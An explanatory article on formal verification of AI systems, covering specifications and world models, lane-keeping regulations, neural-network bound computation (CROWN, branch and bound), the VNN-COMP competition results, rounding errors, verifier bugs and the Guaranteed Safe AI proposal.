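# Guarantees of correctness for AI systems across operating conditions

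## What a guarantee of correctness says

A guarantee of correctness for an AI system is a claim about how the system will behave, together with the assumptions from which the claim follows. Computer engineers have proved such claims for decades, mostly about chips and low-level software. Researchers disagree about whether the same can be done for systems that learn their behaviour from examples. The question matters in practice because these systems now drive cars, read medical scans and operate other software on people's behalf.

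When nobody can show that a system behaves correctly in every condition it may meet, someone usually proposes human oversight, an arrangement in which a person can understand, correct, override or stop the system. People may want oversight because a system is unreliable, but they may also want it for a reliable one.

Whether a system is correct depends on its specification, an exact written statement of what it must or must not do. For example, a program that rounds one third to 0.33 is correct for a shop's till but wrong for exact arithmetic. A guarantee depends just as much on the operating conditions, meaning the inputs, surroundings and uses that the system meets once people deploy it.

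### The system, its surroundings and the property

The computer scientist Jeannette Wing (2021), in *Trustworthy AI*, sets out the usual notation:

M ⊨ P

In the expression M ⊨ P, M is the program or mathematical model being examined, P is a property it should have, and ⊨ means "satisfies". One of Wing's examples of P is freedom from deadlock, in which processes wait for one another forever. A proof of this property shows that no user of M will ever encounter a deadlock. Computer scientists call this formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification for every input in a stated set. The proof covers all these inputs without anyone having to test them one at a time, which would be impossible to finish if the set were very large or infinite.

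Few systems work in isolation, so Wing adds a term for the surroundings:

E, M ⊨ P

If M is a device driver, such as the code a computer uses to run its printer, E might be a model of the operating system. If M is a controller, E is a model of whatever it controls. If M is a whole self-driving car, E has to represent traffic, roads, pedestrians and buildings. An E of this kind, which describes mathematically how the surroundings behave and respond to the system, is also called a world model.

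*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) uses the same three ingredients with different letters. A verifier, a program that searches for proofs, takes in the system, the environment and the property, and returns yes or no. It usually supports a "no" with a counterexample, a particular run of the system that violates the property, and sometimes supports a "yes" with a certificate that others can check.

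E is purely an assumption. If it is false, the proof is still valid but does not apply to the place where the car is driving. An engineer can make almost any guarantee easy to prove by assuming enough. For example, a car with no steering keeps its lane if every road is straight, level and windless.

### The missing specification

Ordinary program verification begins with a specification that a person can read. For a program that sorts a list, the specification is that the output contains the same items as the input, in ascending order. A programmer wrote each part of the program for a reason, so a proof can cover the program part by part.

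A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. Developers use neural networks when they have examples but no general algorithm (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*), and in those cases they tend to lack a specification too. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry ask what the specification would be for the part of a car that tells humans from other objects. A verifier can't use the requirement that the part output "human" exactly when the image shows a human, because it works on arrays of pixel values. Nobody has a formula that picks out the arrays that show a human, and there would have been little reason to train the network if somebody did.

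Writing a formal specification for components that interpret camera images and similar inputs is "extremely difficult, if not impossible", according to *VERIFAI* (2019), a paper on a toolkit for analysing systems with such components. The title of Imperial College London's project page, *neural network verification in search of the missing spec*, also refers to this difficulty.

A network's internal structure is a separate problem. Wing crudely compares a deep network to a tangle of if-then-else statements that no human would be likely to write. Slides from a 2025 talk at the Topos Institute list "no semantically meaningful subcomponents" among the reasons why interactive proof tools, which a person guides step by step, do not work for such networks. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) treat this as the central problem in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. They argue that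 the established methods for safety-critical systems require near-complete understanding of every critical component, which they consider infeasible for machine learning.

A proof can still be possible when people cannot read a network's weights, because specialised verifiers can analyse them by computer. These verifiers cannot supply the property to be proved, though people occasionally can. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Its neural-network version takes five measurements of another aircraft's position and motion and picks one of five pieces of advice. The engineers behind the software wrote nine properties for it. One is that if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network will not advise "clear of conflict". This has the standard form of such specifications: for every input x, if x meets a certain condition, then the output f(x) meets another.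 The engineers could write it because the inputs are distances, angles and speeds, and they knew beforehand what some of the right answers were.

For images, the nearest substitute is robustness, the property that a small change to the input makes only a small change to the output. Robustness is useful but doesn't ensure correct labels, since a network that labels every picture a bicycle is perfectly robust. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that the property should ideally cover exactly the inputs the network will meet in operation, but that in most cases no precise mathematical definition of that set exists. Practitioners commonly draw a small region around each training example and hope that the regions together resemble the set.

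Seshia and colleagues propose to avoid this obstacle by specifying the behaviour of the whole car instead of the recogniser. A requirement such as "keep a minimum distance from every object while moving" doesn't mention the network or pixels. *VERIFAI* takes the same approach. But to prove anything about distances, verifiers then need E to describe everything in a city that affects what the car perceives and how others move. Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can list the variables for rush-hour traffic. Wing proposes that verifiers state their assumptions about data explicitly, as D, M ⊨ P, where D includes data the network has not yet seen. She also asks how anyone could trust the specification of D, and offers tentative answers.

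### "It passed 10,000 tests" and "it cannot leave its lane"

An automated lane-keeping system steers and brakes a car for long stretches of motorway without input from the driver. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the rules for approving one. The active system "shall keep the vehicle inside its lane of travel". This requirement is unusually precise for a driving specification, because the regulation also defines crossing by measuring from the outer edge of the front tyre to the outer edge of the lane marking.

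An engineer could make three quite different claims about such a car:

- For every case in a set X, the car stays in its lane.
- In a case drawn at random from a distribution D, the chance that it leaves its lane is at most p.
- In the n cases that somebody tried, it stayed in its lane.

A single departure refutes the claim about every case in X, however rare the circumstances. The claim with a probability can still be true after a few departures, but it depends on D, the mix of roads, speeds and weather, and may stop holding when that mix changes. The claim about every case in X doesn't depend on how often each case comes up, so changing the mix within X doesn't affect it. The bare record of trials describes only past results, so it makes no prediction that later results could refute.

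Learning theory offers probabilistic claims called "probably approximately correct" bounds. Such a bound guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training examples, the trained system errs on at most a fraction ε of new cases from the same source. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) says that most of these bounds hold only in somewhat unrealistic settings, such as when all examples come independently from one unchanging source, and that even then a meaningful guarantee takes a prohibitive number of examples.

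Suppose the car has passed 10,000 tests, each with a different combination of speed, curve, grip and crosswind. With 130 speeds, 100 curvatures, 20 levels of grip and 50 wind strengths, there are 13 million combinations, so the tests have covered about one in 1,300, even without counting other vehicles on the road. If a mechanical linkage keeps the car in its lane at 80 and 82 km/h, it is fair to infer that it will do so at 81. That inference is less reliable for a trained network, because even very accurate networks can change their output abruptly after an imperceptible change in the input.

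If the tests were random draws from ordinary driving, the record supports a probabilistic claim that the failure rate is below roughly 3 in 10,000, with 95 per cent confidence. Tests can show that the car cannot leave its lane only if there are few enough cases to try them all. Otherwise the maker needs a proof, which rests on premises, for instance that grip never falls below some value and that the camera never misjudges the position of the marking by more than 20 centimetres. On black ice the premise about grip is false, so the car can slide into the next lane even though the proof is valid.

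The requirements in the United Nations text apply to any combination of parameters in which the system should work, so they are worded as claims about every case. Regulators accept much more limited evidence. For systems limited to 60 km/h, the lane-keeping test on the track must last at least five minutes. For conditions that nobody tested, the manufacturer must satisfy the approval authority in an audit that the car remains under safe control.

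The newest rules rely more openly on argument. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), a UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on June 24, 2026. The regulation is based on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Manufacturers have to show that the system poses no unreasonable risk. In the lane-keeping regulation, "unreasonable" means a higher overall risk than with a competent and careful human driver. That standard compares rates, so it is much weaker than a claim about every case.

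However, a claim about every case in X can be less valuable than a weaker claim about a wider range of conditions. For example, a proof that covers only dry, empty, straight roads may be less useful to a passenger than a well-founded failure rate for the roads people use.

### Which conditions "all" covers

Makers of automated vehicles specify the conditions in which a system is designed to operate, called its operational design domain (ODD). For a lane-keeping car, these include road type, region, time of day, weather, traffic and speed. The regulation restricts such cars to roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic, and it caps their speed at 130 km/h. Each manufacturer declares its own limits within those bounds.

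"Correct in all operating conditions" can therefore mean two things. It may mean every condition inside the ODD, which is a large but bounded claim, or every condition in the world, including floods, unmarked farm tracks and a country whose road signs the system has never processed. People who disagree about whether AI systems can be "guaranteed" sometimes seem to be just using "all" differently. In Britain, the limits of the ODD can decide whether a car is confirmed as self-driving, even when the car and its software stay the same. Under the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, officials check that a car's approval includes the United Kingdom in its ODD before they confirm it as self-driving there.

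An ODD also specifies less than an E. "Motorway, daylight, up to 130 km/h" describes where, when and how fast the car may drive, but not how things behave there. The regulation has to add such descriptions separately. In one of its models for deciding which collisions a car ought to avoid, other vehicles brake at no more than 7 metres per second squared and the automated car needs 0.75 seconds to react. A car can stay within its ODD and still encounter a lorry that hits a bridge and stops faster than the model allows.

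It is unclear what a comparable declaration for a general-purpose chatbot would contain, because the chatbot's operating conditions include anything a user may type.

### Meeting the specification and choosing it

Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, while validation checks whether the specification is the right one. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that verification can, in principle, be perfectly accurate because it compares one exact object with another, whereas validation compares an exact object with what people need in a world that nobody has fully described. In their view, the hardest and most error-prone part of engineering a system is often working out which properties of the environment to assume.

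The lane-keeping rules have already been corrected in this way. The original version, reproduced in the Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), barred a car from crossing the lane marking when it swerved to avoid a collision. The 2023 version allows the crossing if the car's sensors can detect whether the other lane is safe to enter. It also allows a car to leave its lane for an ordinary lane change, to open a corridor for emergency vehicles, and to pass an obstacle that partly blocks the road.

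A car with a flawless proof that it obeyed the 2021 text would still have hit an obstacle it had too little room to brake for, even with an empty lane beside it, because the text required it to stay between its markings. A verifier's counterexamples are violations of the specification, so it could never have reported this collision as a fault, and somebody had to look at the rule and judge that it was wrong.

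### Two senses in which oversight may be required

Human oversight is functionally required when no available arrangement would reach the required level of safety without it. For example, UN Regulation No. 171 (EUR-Lex text) covers driver assistance systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. Only an automated driving system may let the driver disengage, because only such a system can, by definition, manage all the situations one would reasonably expect within its operational design domain (ODD). An assistance system cannot, so the driver has to watch it. Because the requirement depends on the available technology and the chosen level of safety, a better sensor can remove the need for oversight and a stricter standard can restore it.

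Oversight is ethically required when people are owed it, even if it does not reduce errors. For example, a defendant might be owed a judge who can hear an objection and change the ruling, even if software alone would make fewer mistakes. Whether anyone is owed this is a moral and legal question that a lower error rate would not settle by itself. Oversight can also be needed for practical reasons without being owed to anyone. A factory may need a technician to watch an automated pump because the pump sometimes jams.

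## Proofs about a neural network over a set of inputs

A trained neural network is a fixed formula, so a verifier can compute limits on its output that hold for every input in a set X. If those limits lie inside the range of safe outputs, the network is safe for every input in X. However, limits that are easy to compute tend to be too loose to prove anything useful.

### Computing the bounds

Most of the networks that verifiers handle alternate two kinds of step. One multiplies numbers by weights and adds them up. The other applies a simple function to each sum, usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative numbers with zero. A network with two ReLUs is small enough to check by hand:

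f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), for x between 0 and 2

The second term is zero up to x = 1, so f(x) = x. Above x = 1, the second term cancels any further increase, so f(x) stays at 1. The true range of outputs is therefore [0, 1].

Interval propagation, the method that needs the least computation, calculates a lowest and a highest possible value at each step. As x goes from 0 to 2, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1. The method therefore bounds their difference between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. The output always stays within [−1, 2], but this interval is three times as wide as the true range, [0, 1]. To reach −1, x would have to be 0 in the first term and 2 in the second. The method allows this because it treats the two terms as independent, although both depend on the same x. In a deep network, the resulting loss of precision gets worse with each layer.

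An algorithm called CROWN keeps track of x by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. Suppose the number z that enters a ReLU can be anywhere from l to u. If z can't be negative, the ReLU does nothing, and if z can't be positive, the output is zero, so in both cases one line describes it exactly. Otherwise the graph has a bend, and the lines are:

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. The lower line passes through the origin and can have any slope λ between 0 and 1.

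In the example, x is never negative, so ReLU(x) is just x. For the second ReLU, z = x − 1 runs from −1 to 1, which makes the upper line x/2 and the lower line λ(x − 1). Subtracting these from x gives:

x/2 ≤ f(x) ≤ x − λ(x − 1)

The left side is never below 0. With λ = 1, the right side equals 1 for every x, so the bounds are [0, 1], which are exact. With λ = 0, the right side is x, which can reach 2, so the bounds are [0, 2]. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives valid bounds, but a bad choice can make them much looser. A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts the slope of each ReLU step by step to tighten the bounds.

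In a larger network, CROWN works backwards from the output and combines the lines of all the layers into two linear functions of the input, one above the output and one below it. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, explain that CROWN's bounds are much tighter than interval bounds because they keep the dependence on the original input through every layer.

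### Splitting the problem

A verifier is sound if it never reports that a property holds when it does not. It is complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the property holds. Interval propagation and CROWN are sound but incomplete. For example, a verifier that has only the interval bound [−1, 2] on f(x) cannot tell whether f(x) stays below 1.5, so it has to return "unknown".

Branch and bound makes the method complete. When the bounds are too loose, the verifier splits the problem into parts, computes bounds for each, and keeps splitting the parts that remain undecided. In the example, a single split at x = 1 makes the bounds exact, and no slope has to be chosen. On the left half, the second ReLU is always zero, so f(x) = x. On the right half, both ReLUs are linear, so f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1. Splitting also improves interval bounds, but more slowly. On a piece of width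 w to the right of 1, the range is 1 − w to 1 + w, so proving that f(x) stays below 1.1 requires pieces narrower than 0.1.

Verifiers can split the range of an input, as here, or they can split a ReLU into the case where z is positive and the case where it is negative. Once they have fixed the case of every ReLU, the network is linear and easy to analyse exactly, so the procedure must finish eventually. But n undecided ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for n = 300. In practice, a good bound often settles an enormous group of combinations at once, so the verifier doesn't have to check each one separately.

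Nobody knows how to avoid this growth in the worst case, because exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Solutions to NP-complete problems are easy to check, but no one has found a fast method that solves every case of any of these problems, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for all. The proof shows that a network can encode 3-SAT, a logic problem that asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause has a form such as "a or not b or c".

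In outline, the encoding represents true as 1 and false as 0. The expression ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c) is then 1 if the example clause is false and 0 if it is true, so the sum of one such term per clause is zero exactly when every clause is satisfied. The network's inputs can also take values such as 0.3, which are neither true nor false. A second sum rules these out with terms like a − ReLU(2a − 1), which is zero only when a is 0 or 1. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether both sums can be zero at once could solve any 3-SAT puzzle quickly. NP-completeness describes the hardest networks, though, and particular networks can be much easier to verify.

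### From Reluplex to the annual competition

This proof appeared in 2017, in the paper by Guy Katz and colleagues that introduced Reluplex, one of the first verifiers for ReLU networks. Reluplex extended the simplex algorithm, a standard method for systems of linear inequalities, to handle ReLUs. Its best-known application was the neural-network version of ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system. This version has 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs in six layers. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

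ACAS Xu is now one of the easier benchmarks in VNN-COMP, an annual contest between verifiers. It has 186 cases, each pairing one of the 45 networks with one of ten properties, and a time limit of 116 seconds per case. In 2025 three tools solved all 186. In 47 cases the solution was a counterexample, so the network did not have the property its engineers wanted.

A tool in the contest earns 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and nothing for running out of time, and it loses 150 points for a wrong answer. Seven tools finished in 2025, and they faced 25 benchmarks, of which 16 belonged to the main track. The winner was α,β-CROWN, which runs CROWN-style bounds and branch and bound on graphics processors (GPUs). Its results on six of the main benchmarks were:

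| Task of the networks | Parameters in each network | Cases | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classifying sentences sent to chatbots | 4,000 | 1,080 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| Detecting malware | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 150 | 131 | 19 | 0 |
| Recognising objects when the camera moves | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 100 | 94 | 5 | 1 |
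| Classifying small images under a short time limit | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 180 | 22 | 131 | 27 |
| Sorting images into 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 100 | 29 | 71 |

The undecided cases are not a fair sample of what verifiers find hard. For the 100-category benchmark, the designers had already removed the images that plain CROWN could handle and allowed only 100 seconds per case.

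The sets of inputs are often tiny. In the camera benchmark, the permitted movement is as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, so a proof is of little use for a robot that drives around a room. In the sentence benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verified network is a small classifier that takes 30 numbers per sentence as input. A proof covers every point in a box around several rewordings of one sentence. It does not cover the language model, and many points in the box may not correspond to any sentence.

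The largest network in the 2025 contest had 138 million parameters, but some of the cases for it covered changes to only a single pixel. The contest also included two vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models. These were kept small enough to verify, with two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters, and they label only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly.

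Memory is one obstacle to verifying larger networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin needed about 27 gigabytes of GPU memory to verify a network with a single very wide hidden layer. Splitting the work between two GPUs halved the memory on each, but in deeper networks their method had to fall back on intervals for some layers. This shifted the bounds by up to 792 in a six-layer network, whereas the bounds for a two-layer network had shown practically no change. A second method cut peak memory by 34 to 39 per cent without changing the bounds. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) report in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that scaling to more than a few million neurons remains a challenge.

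The 2026 contest was bigger, with 13 tools and 3,373 cases in the main track (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). α,β-CROWN won again and left 209 cases undecided, about 6 per cent. A deliberately basic entry called SuperSimple, which searches for a counterexample and then tries CROWN without any splitting, settled 1,551 cases, so simple methods can settle nearly half of the track. Second place went to Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University made in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It settled only 56 fewer cases than the winner, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it.

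One of the new benchmarks gives an idea of how much accuracy is lost and how much computing time proofs need, even when developers train networks to be provably robust. For each network, the verifier α,β-CROWN tried to prove for 10,000 test images that small changes to the pixels would not alter a correct label. One network labelled 83.5 per cent of the images correctly, and the verifier proved that 66.0 per cent of all the images would keep their correct label if every pixel changed by up to 2/255 of the brightness scale. For a network of the same design trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. Across six networks and 60,000 attempts, the verifier reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per attempt 2,994 times.

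### A steering network in fog, at night and in low sun

Weather changes an image's pixels much more than most benchmarks do. If every pixel could change enough to turn day into night, the set would also include images that no camera could take, and a network might well fail on those. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, therefore verified a much narrower set, the blends between a clear image and a bad-weather image of the same scene.

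They worked in CARLA, an open driving simulator. A car with one front camera drove at a constant 20 miles per hour on two roads, a highway and an urban arterial road with tighter corners. The network controlled only the steering. For each road, they trained one network on clear conditions alone and another on a mixture of clear conditions, fog, night and low sun. The four networks were small, with 5,152 to 101,888 ReLUs.

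At regular positions along each road, the team rendered one clear image and one image in, say, fog, from exactly the same camera position. They then defined a blend for every strength s from 0 to 1:

x(s) = x_clear + s(x_fog − x_clear)

The verifier now handles one unknown number at each position instead of thousands of pixels. Ghalan and colleagues split the range of s into 16 sub-intervals at each position, used CROWN to bound how far the steering could move from its clear-weather value in each sub-interval, and kept the largest bound. With only four sub-intervals, the bounds were looser, and the bound for one case was 1.07 times the permitted deviation.

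They based the permitted deviation on the width of the lane, which leaves a centred car 0.67 metres to spare on either side. If the steering is off by a constant angle δ, in radians, the car drifts sideways by v²T²δ/2L in T seconds, where v is its speed and L is the distance between its axles. With T = 1.85 seconds, an error of about 0.84 degrees produces a drift of 0.67 metres. They fitted this value of T to the steering error at which the car began to leave the lane on highway laps, and reused it for the arterial road.

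They compared this tolerance with the average deviation over a whole lap, because a jerk that soon reverses hardly moves the car. An earlier version of the test used only the worst image and rejected networks that drove well. A network is "certified" for a condition if its average deviation cannot exceed the tolerance, even when the strength varies freely from one position to the next. Trying ten strengths at each of the arterial road's 133 positions would mean testing 10¹³³ combinations, whereas computing the bound took a few minutes on one GPU.

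The team also drove three laps with each network in each condition, always at full strength. Excluding clear weather, where the deviation is zero by definition, the proofs agreed with the driving in 10 of the 12 combinations of network and condition. They agreed in all six on the highway, where the clear-trained network handled fog but failed at night and in low sun, and the mixed-trained network handled every condition. On the arterial road, the clear-trained network left its lane in all three conditions and could not be certified in any of them.

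Both disagreements came from the mixed-trained network on the arterial road, which stayed in its lane in fog and at night but could not be certified for either. The team found sequences of strengths at which the network's steering reached 1.18 times the tolerance in fog and 1.21 times at night, so even exact bounds would not have allowed certification. However, these sequences let the fog thicken or thin by any amount about every 14 metres, which may never happen in real weather. At any constant strength along the whole road, the network stayed within the tolerance.

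The paper's title refers to the result for the clear-trained network on the arterial road. In fog at full strength, the network's average deviation was 0.69 times the tolerance, so it would have passed if the deviation had been calculated only at full strength. At a strength of 0.41, the deviation was 1.01 times the tolerance. In low sun, it was 0.37 times the tolerance at full strength and 1.87 times at a strength of 0.60. Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the failure was "between the test cases the whole time".

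The laps do not really support that conclusion. The car left its lane on every fog lap, but those laps were all in full-strength fog, where the calculated deviation of 0.69 was within the tolerance. The figure of 1.01 cannot explain the failures because it applies to fog at strength 0.41, in which nobody drove. The figure of 0.69 wrongly implied that the car would stay in its lane in full-strength fog. This may be partly because the calculation measures deviation from the network's own clear-weather steering, which was itself imperfect. In clear weather the car had already strayed up to 0.42 metres from the centre of the lane, yet the tolerance assumes that all 0.67 metres are available.

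The calculated ratio grows with the square of the fitted constant T, so reducing T by about a hundredth of a second would bring the ratio of 1.01 back to the tolerance. The highway results are much less sensitive to T, and none of them changes over a 1.7-fold range of T. On the arterial road, the size of the bound was also a poor guide to how well the car drove. The mixed-trained network was certified in low sun, where the car strayed the full 0.67 metres allowed, but was refused certification at night, where the car strayed only 0.30 metres.

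A blend may also not resemble real weather. Real fog hides distant objects far more than near ones, and fog of half the density does not look like an even mixture of a clear image and a foggy one. A blend of day and night shows a sunlit road with faint headlights on it. Such differences seem to matter. The team first tried a standard formula for fog, which matched the simulator's fog fairly well, but the network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's. They left out rain because CARLA draws it with a random element that two fixed images cannot capture.

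The study used only simulation, with one speed and one camera, so it gives no direct evidence about a real car on a real road. It does show that a verifier can cover a continuous range of conditions for a network that steers from images, which no number of laps could do. I would trust the highway results as a demonstration of the method, and treat the arterial results as a reason to run test drives at the strengths the calculation identified.

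### Rounding errors

Most proofs treat a network as a function of real numbers with unlimited precision, but computers round after nearly every operation. Manino and colleagues give the example of x/(1 + |x|), which some networks use in place of ReLU. It is easy to prove that this function never decreases as x grows, but the proof doesn't hold for a program that computes it in standard 32-bit arithmetic. There, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, and a slightly larger input of about 15.000003 gives about 0.93749994.

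Rounding also makes the order of operations matter, because (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). Two machines that add the same numbers in different orders can therefore produce different outputs from the same network. The organisers of VNN-COMP saw this in 2025, when some counterexamples violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another. Manino and colleagues report that such discrepancies are large enough to invalidate many of the proofs that neural network verifiers produce.

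A verifier can round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that its own arithmetic never makes the bounds too narrow. PyRAT's developers say that their tool, which came third in both contests, remains sound under floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor. But the program that runs in a car may still carry out the operations differently, and the standard file format for networks does not record enough detail to tell whether it does.

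Engineers often store weights with fewer digits to save memory, which introduces larger errors. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) account for these errors by letting each weight vary within a small interval and proving the property for every value in it. With errors as large as 8-bit storage causes in one layer of a digit-recognition network, their tool proved that 69 of 100 images would keep their label, while an earlier method proved this for 13. The tool does not yet model the rounding that happens while a network with such weights runs.

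The most direct remedy is to verify the program, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight verifiers for ordinary software on 912 small programs containing neural networks or parts of them, the largest with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the correct answer for 11 per cent of the programs, gave a wrong answer for 3 per cent, and left the rest undecided. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Engineers therefore currently have to choose between tools that can handle a useful network but treat its arithmetic as exact, and tools that model the rounding but can rarely handle such a network.

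For the 2026 contest, Ladner and colleagues tightened the rules on counterexamples. The input must now satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers run the network on it in one fixed software environment. If the output violates the property only when they allow an error of 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the organisers do not count the result against a tool that claimed a proof. They acknowledge that the answer in these cases depends on the implementation.

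### Bugs in verifiers

Verifiers are complicated programs, and they have bugs. In the main track of the 2026 contest, the organisers counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from fourth-placed NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN. A newcomer, Agate, had 955, which its developer attributes partly to a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples.

A verification tool can give wrong answers even without a bug. In 2025 the tool NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 cases in the 100-category image benchmark, while α,β-CROWN produced counterexamples for 29, so at least 19 cases received both answers. The first round of scoring penalised neither tool. When the organisers rescored the contest with a small allowance for rounding, they counted 19 of NNV's answers as wrong. The contest report does not give a reason, but NNV has a mode that relies on sampling and offers only probabilistic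 guarantees, which may explain the errors.

Anyone can check a claimed counterexample by running the network on it, but a false proof is much harder to detect because the correct answer is usually unknown. Some benchmarks therefore use problems whose answers their designers know in advance. One converts 3-SAT puzzles with known solutions into networks, and another places counterexamples where the usual search methods tend to miss them. The tool SobolBox samples a network's outputs and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. In 2025 it gave 33 wrong answers on 100 puzzles from the first benchmark.

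A verifier can also prove the wrong property because it parses the specification incorrectly. Until 2026 the contest's specification language had no formal grammar, so each team wrote its own program to read it, and the tools accepted slightly different variants of the language. The new version has a formal grammar and shared software for reading specifications.

Another approach is to prove that the verification tool itself works correctly. Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, did this for the part of a tool called VERAPAK that splits a region of inputs into smaller ones. If that part dropped a piece, VERAPAK could declare a region safe without examining all of it. They modeled the splitting procedure in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker, and proved that the pieces always cover the original region, never overlap,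 and that the splitting eventually stops. The proof assumes that a sorting function from an outside library works correctly and that the other parts of the tool are sound. It also uses exact real numbers, while VERAPAK is a Python program that rounds. To narrow this gap, they checked that the Python program behaved as the model requires on many generated inputs, but these tests do not prove that it always does.

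A verifier can instead write out each proof in enough detail for a second, much simpler program to check it. The verifier may then contain bugs, as long as the checker rejects any faulty proof. Davis and colleagues mention a checker of this kind, formally verified by its developers, for the verifier Marabou. The organisers of VNN-COMP want to require such proofs eventually. For now, they accept a tool's claim that a property holds unless another tool finds a valid counterexample.

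## From the proved model to the real world

Suppose that a verifier has no bugs, allows for every rounding error and returns a proof. The proof still holds only inside a world model, which somebody had to write or train. Let p be the highest chance of a violation that the proof allows inside the model, and let q be the chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters. Then:

chance of a violation ≤ p + q

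If p is one in a million and q is one in a hundred, the bound is about one in a hundred. A better proof that lowers p to one in a billion would hardly change the bound. A proof within the model cannot determine q, because q depends on how the model differs from the world. Engineers have to estimate q from experiments and from experience with similar systems.

The specification can also contain a mistake, as the 2021 lane-keeping rule did. Much of the dispute about guarantees for advanced AI is therefore about whether anyone can make models and specifications good enough for the proofs to be useful.

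### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches that give each AI system a quantitative safety guarantee. A verifier certifies that, within a world model, the system meets a safety specification, which states what effects are acceptable. This is close to Wing's E, M ⊨ P, and Wing is a co-author of the paper.

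Under the proposal, E should cover much more than it does in ordinary verification, including every future effect that bears on the specification and effects on people among them. To prove that a system never takes an action that harms a human, for instance, a verifier needs formal definitions of harm and causation, and a model of which actions lead to harm. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that neither term is easy to formalise. They suggest using several specifications at once, or a probability distribution over specifications, and want society to decide by collective deliberation how much risk to permit.

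The strongest guarantee they consider is a proof that the system always meets its specification. A weaker one is a proved upper limit on the probability of a violation. The weakest is an estimate of that limit, which approaches the right value the longer the computation runs but may be too low whenever it stops.

They also grade each component on its own scale. The scale for world models starts with no explicit model, which leaves the assumptions hidden in the training data. It then moves up through learned simulators that nobody can inspect and causal models that human experts have audited, to models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics. The scale for verifiers runs from no quantitative guarantee, through various kinds of testing, to formal proof. A system can do well on one scale and badly on another. For example, a flawless proof about a learned simulator that nobody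 can inspect would have a p of zero and an unknown q.

An inexact model can still support a true guarantee. Where feasible, Dalrymple and colleagues want the model to be a conservative over-approximation, which allows everything that can really happen and possibly more. If a system is safe in every case the model allows, it is also safe in every real case. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs v²/2μg metres to stop once its brakes engage, where μ measures the grip of the road and g is the acceleration due to gravity. On dry tarmac, with μ = 0.8, that is about 25 metres. An engineer who doesn't know the exact grip can assume that μ is at least 0.3 and make the car keep a gap of 68 metres. The proof then covers dry roads, most wet roads and any mixture of the two, without a model of how tyres grip. Covering ice, with μ = 0.1, would require a gap of 204 metres, which a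 car cannot keep in a city.

Nobody can write such limits by hand for a warehouse full of people, so some researchers want AI systems to learn their world models. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, outlines a system that would keep estimating how far its learned model is from the real environment, so that a verifier can withdraw the guarantee where the model is unreliable. In one example, a delivery robot discovers a shortcut it has rarely visited. The model predicts that the route is safe, but forklifts the robot has never seen also use it, so the verifier should mark the route as uncertified. The paper presents a research agenda, not a working system, and Delgrange writes that existing methods for verifying during learning rest on assumptions that "collapse" in open-ended settings.

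High accuracy would not be enough either. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, point out that a planner tends to favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. The planner compares many actions and picks whichever looks best, and an optimistic error makes an action look better. A model could be right about 99.9 per cent of actions and still be wrong about most of those the planner picks. So q depends on the planner as well as the model, and it can rise when a more capable system searches through more options.

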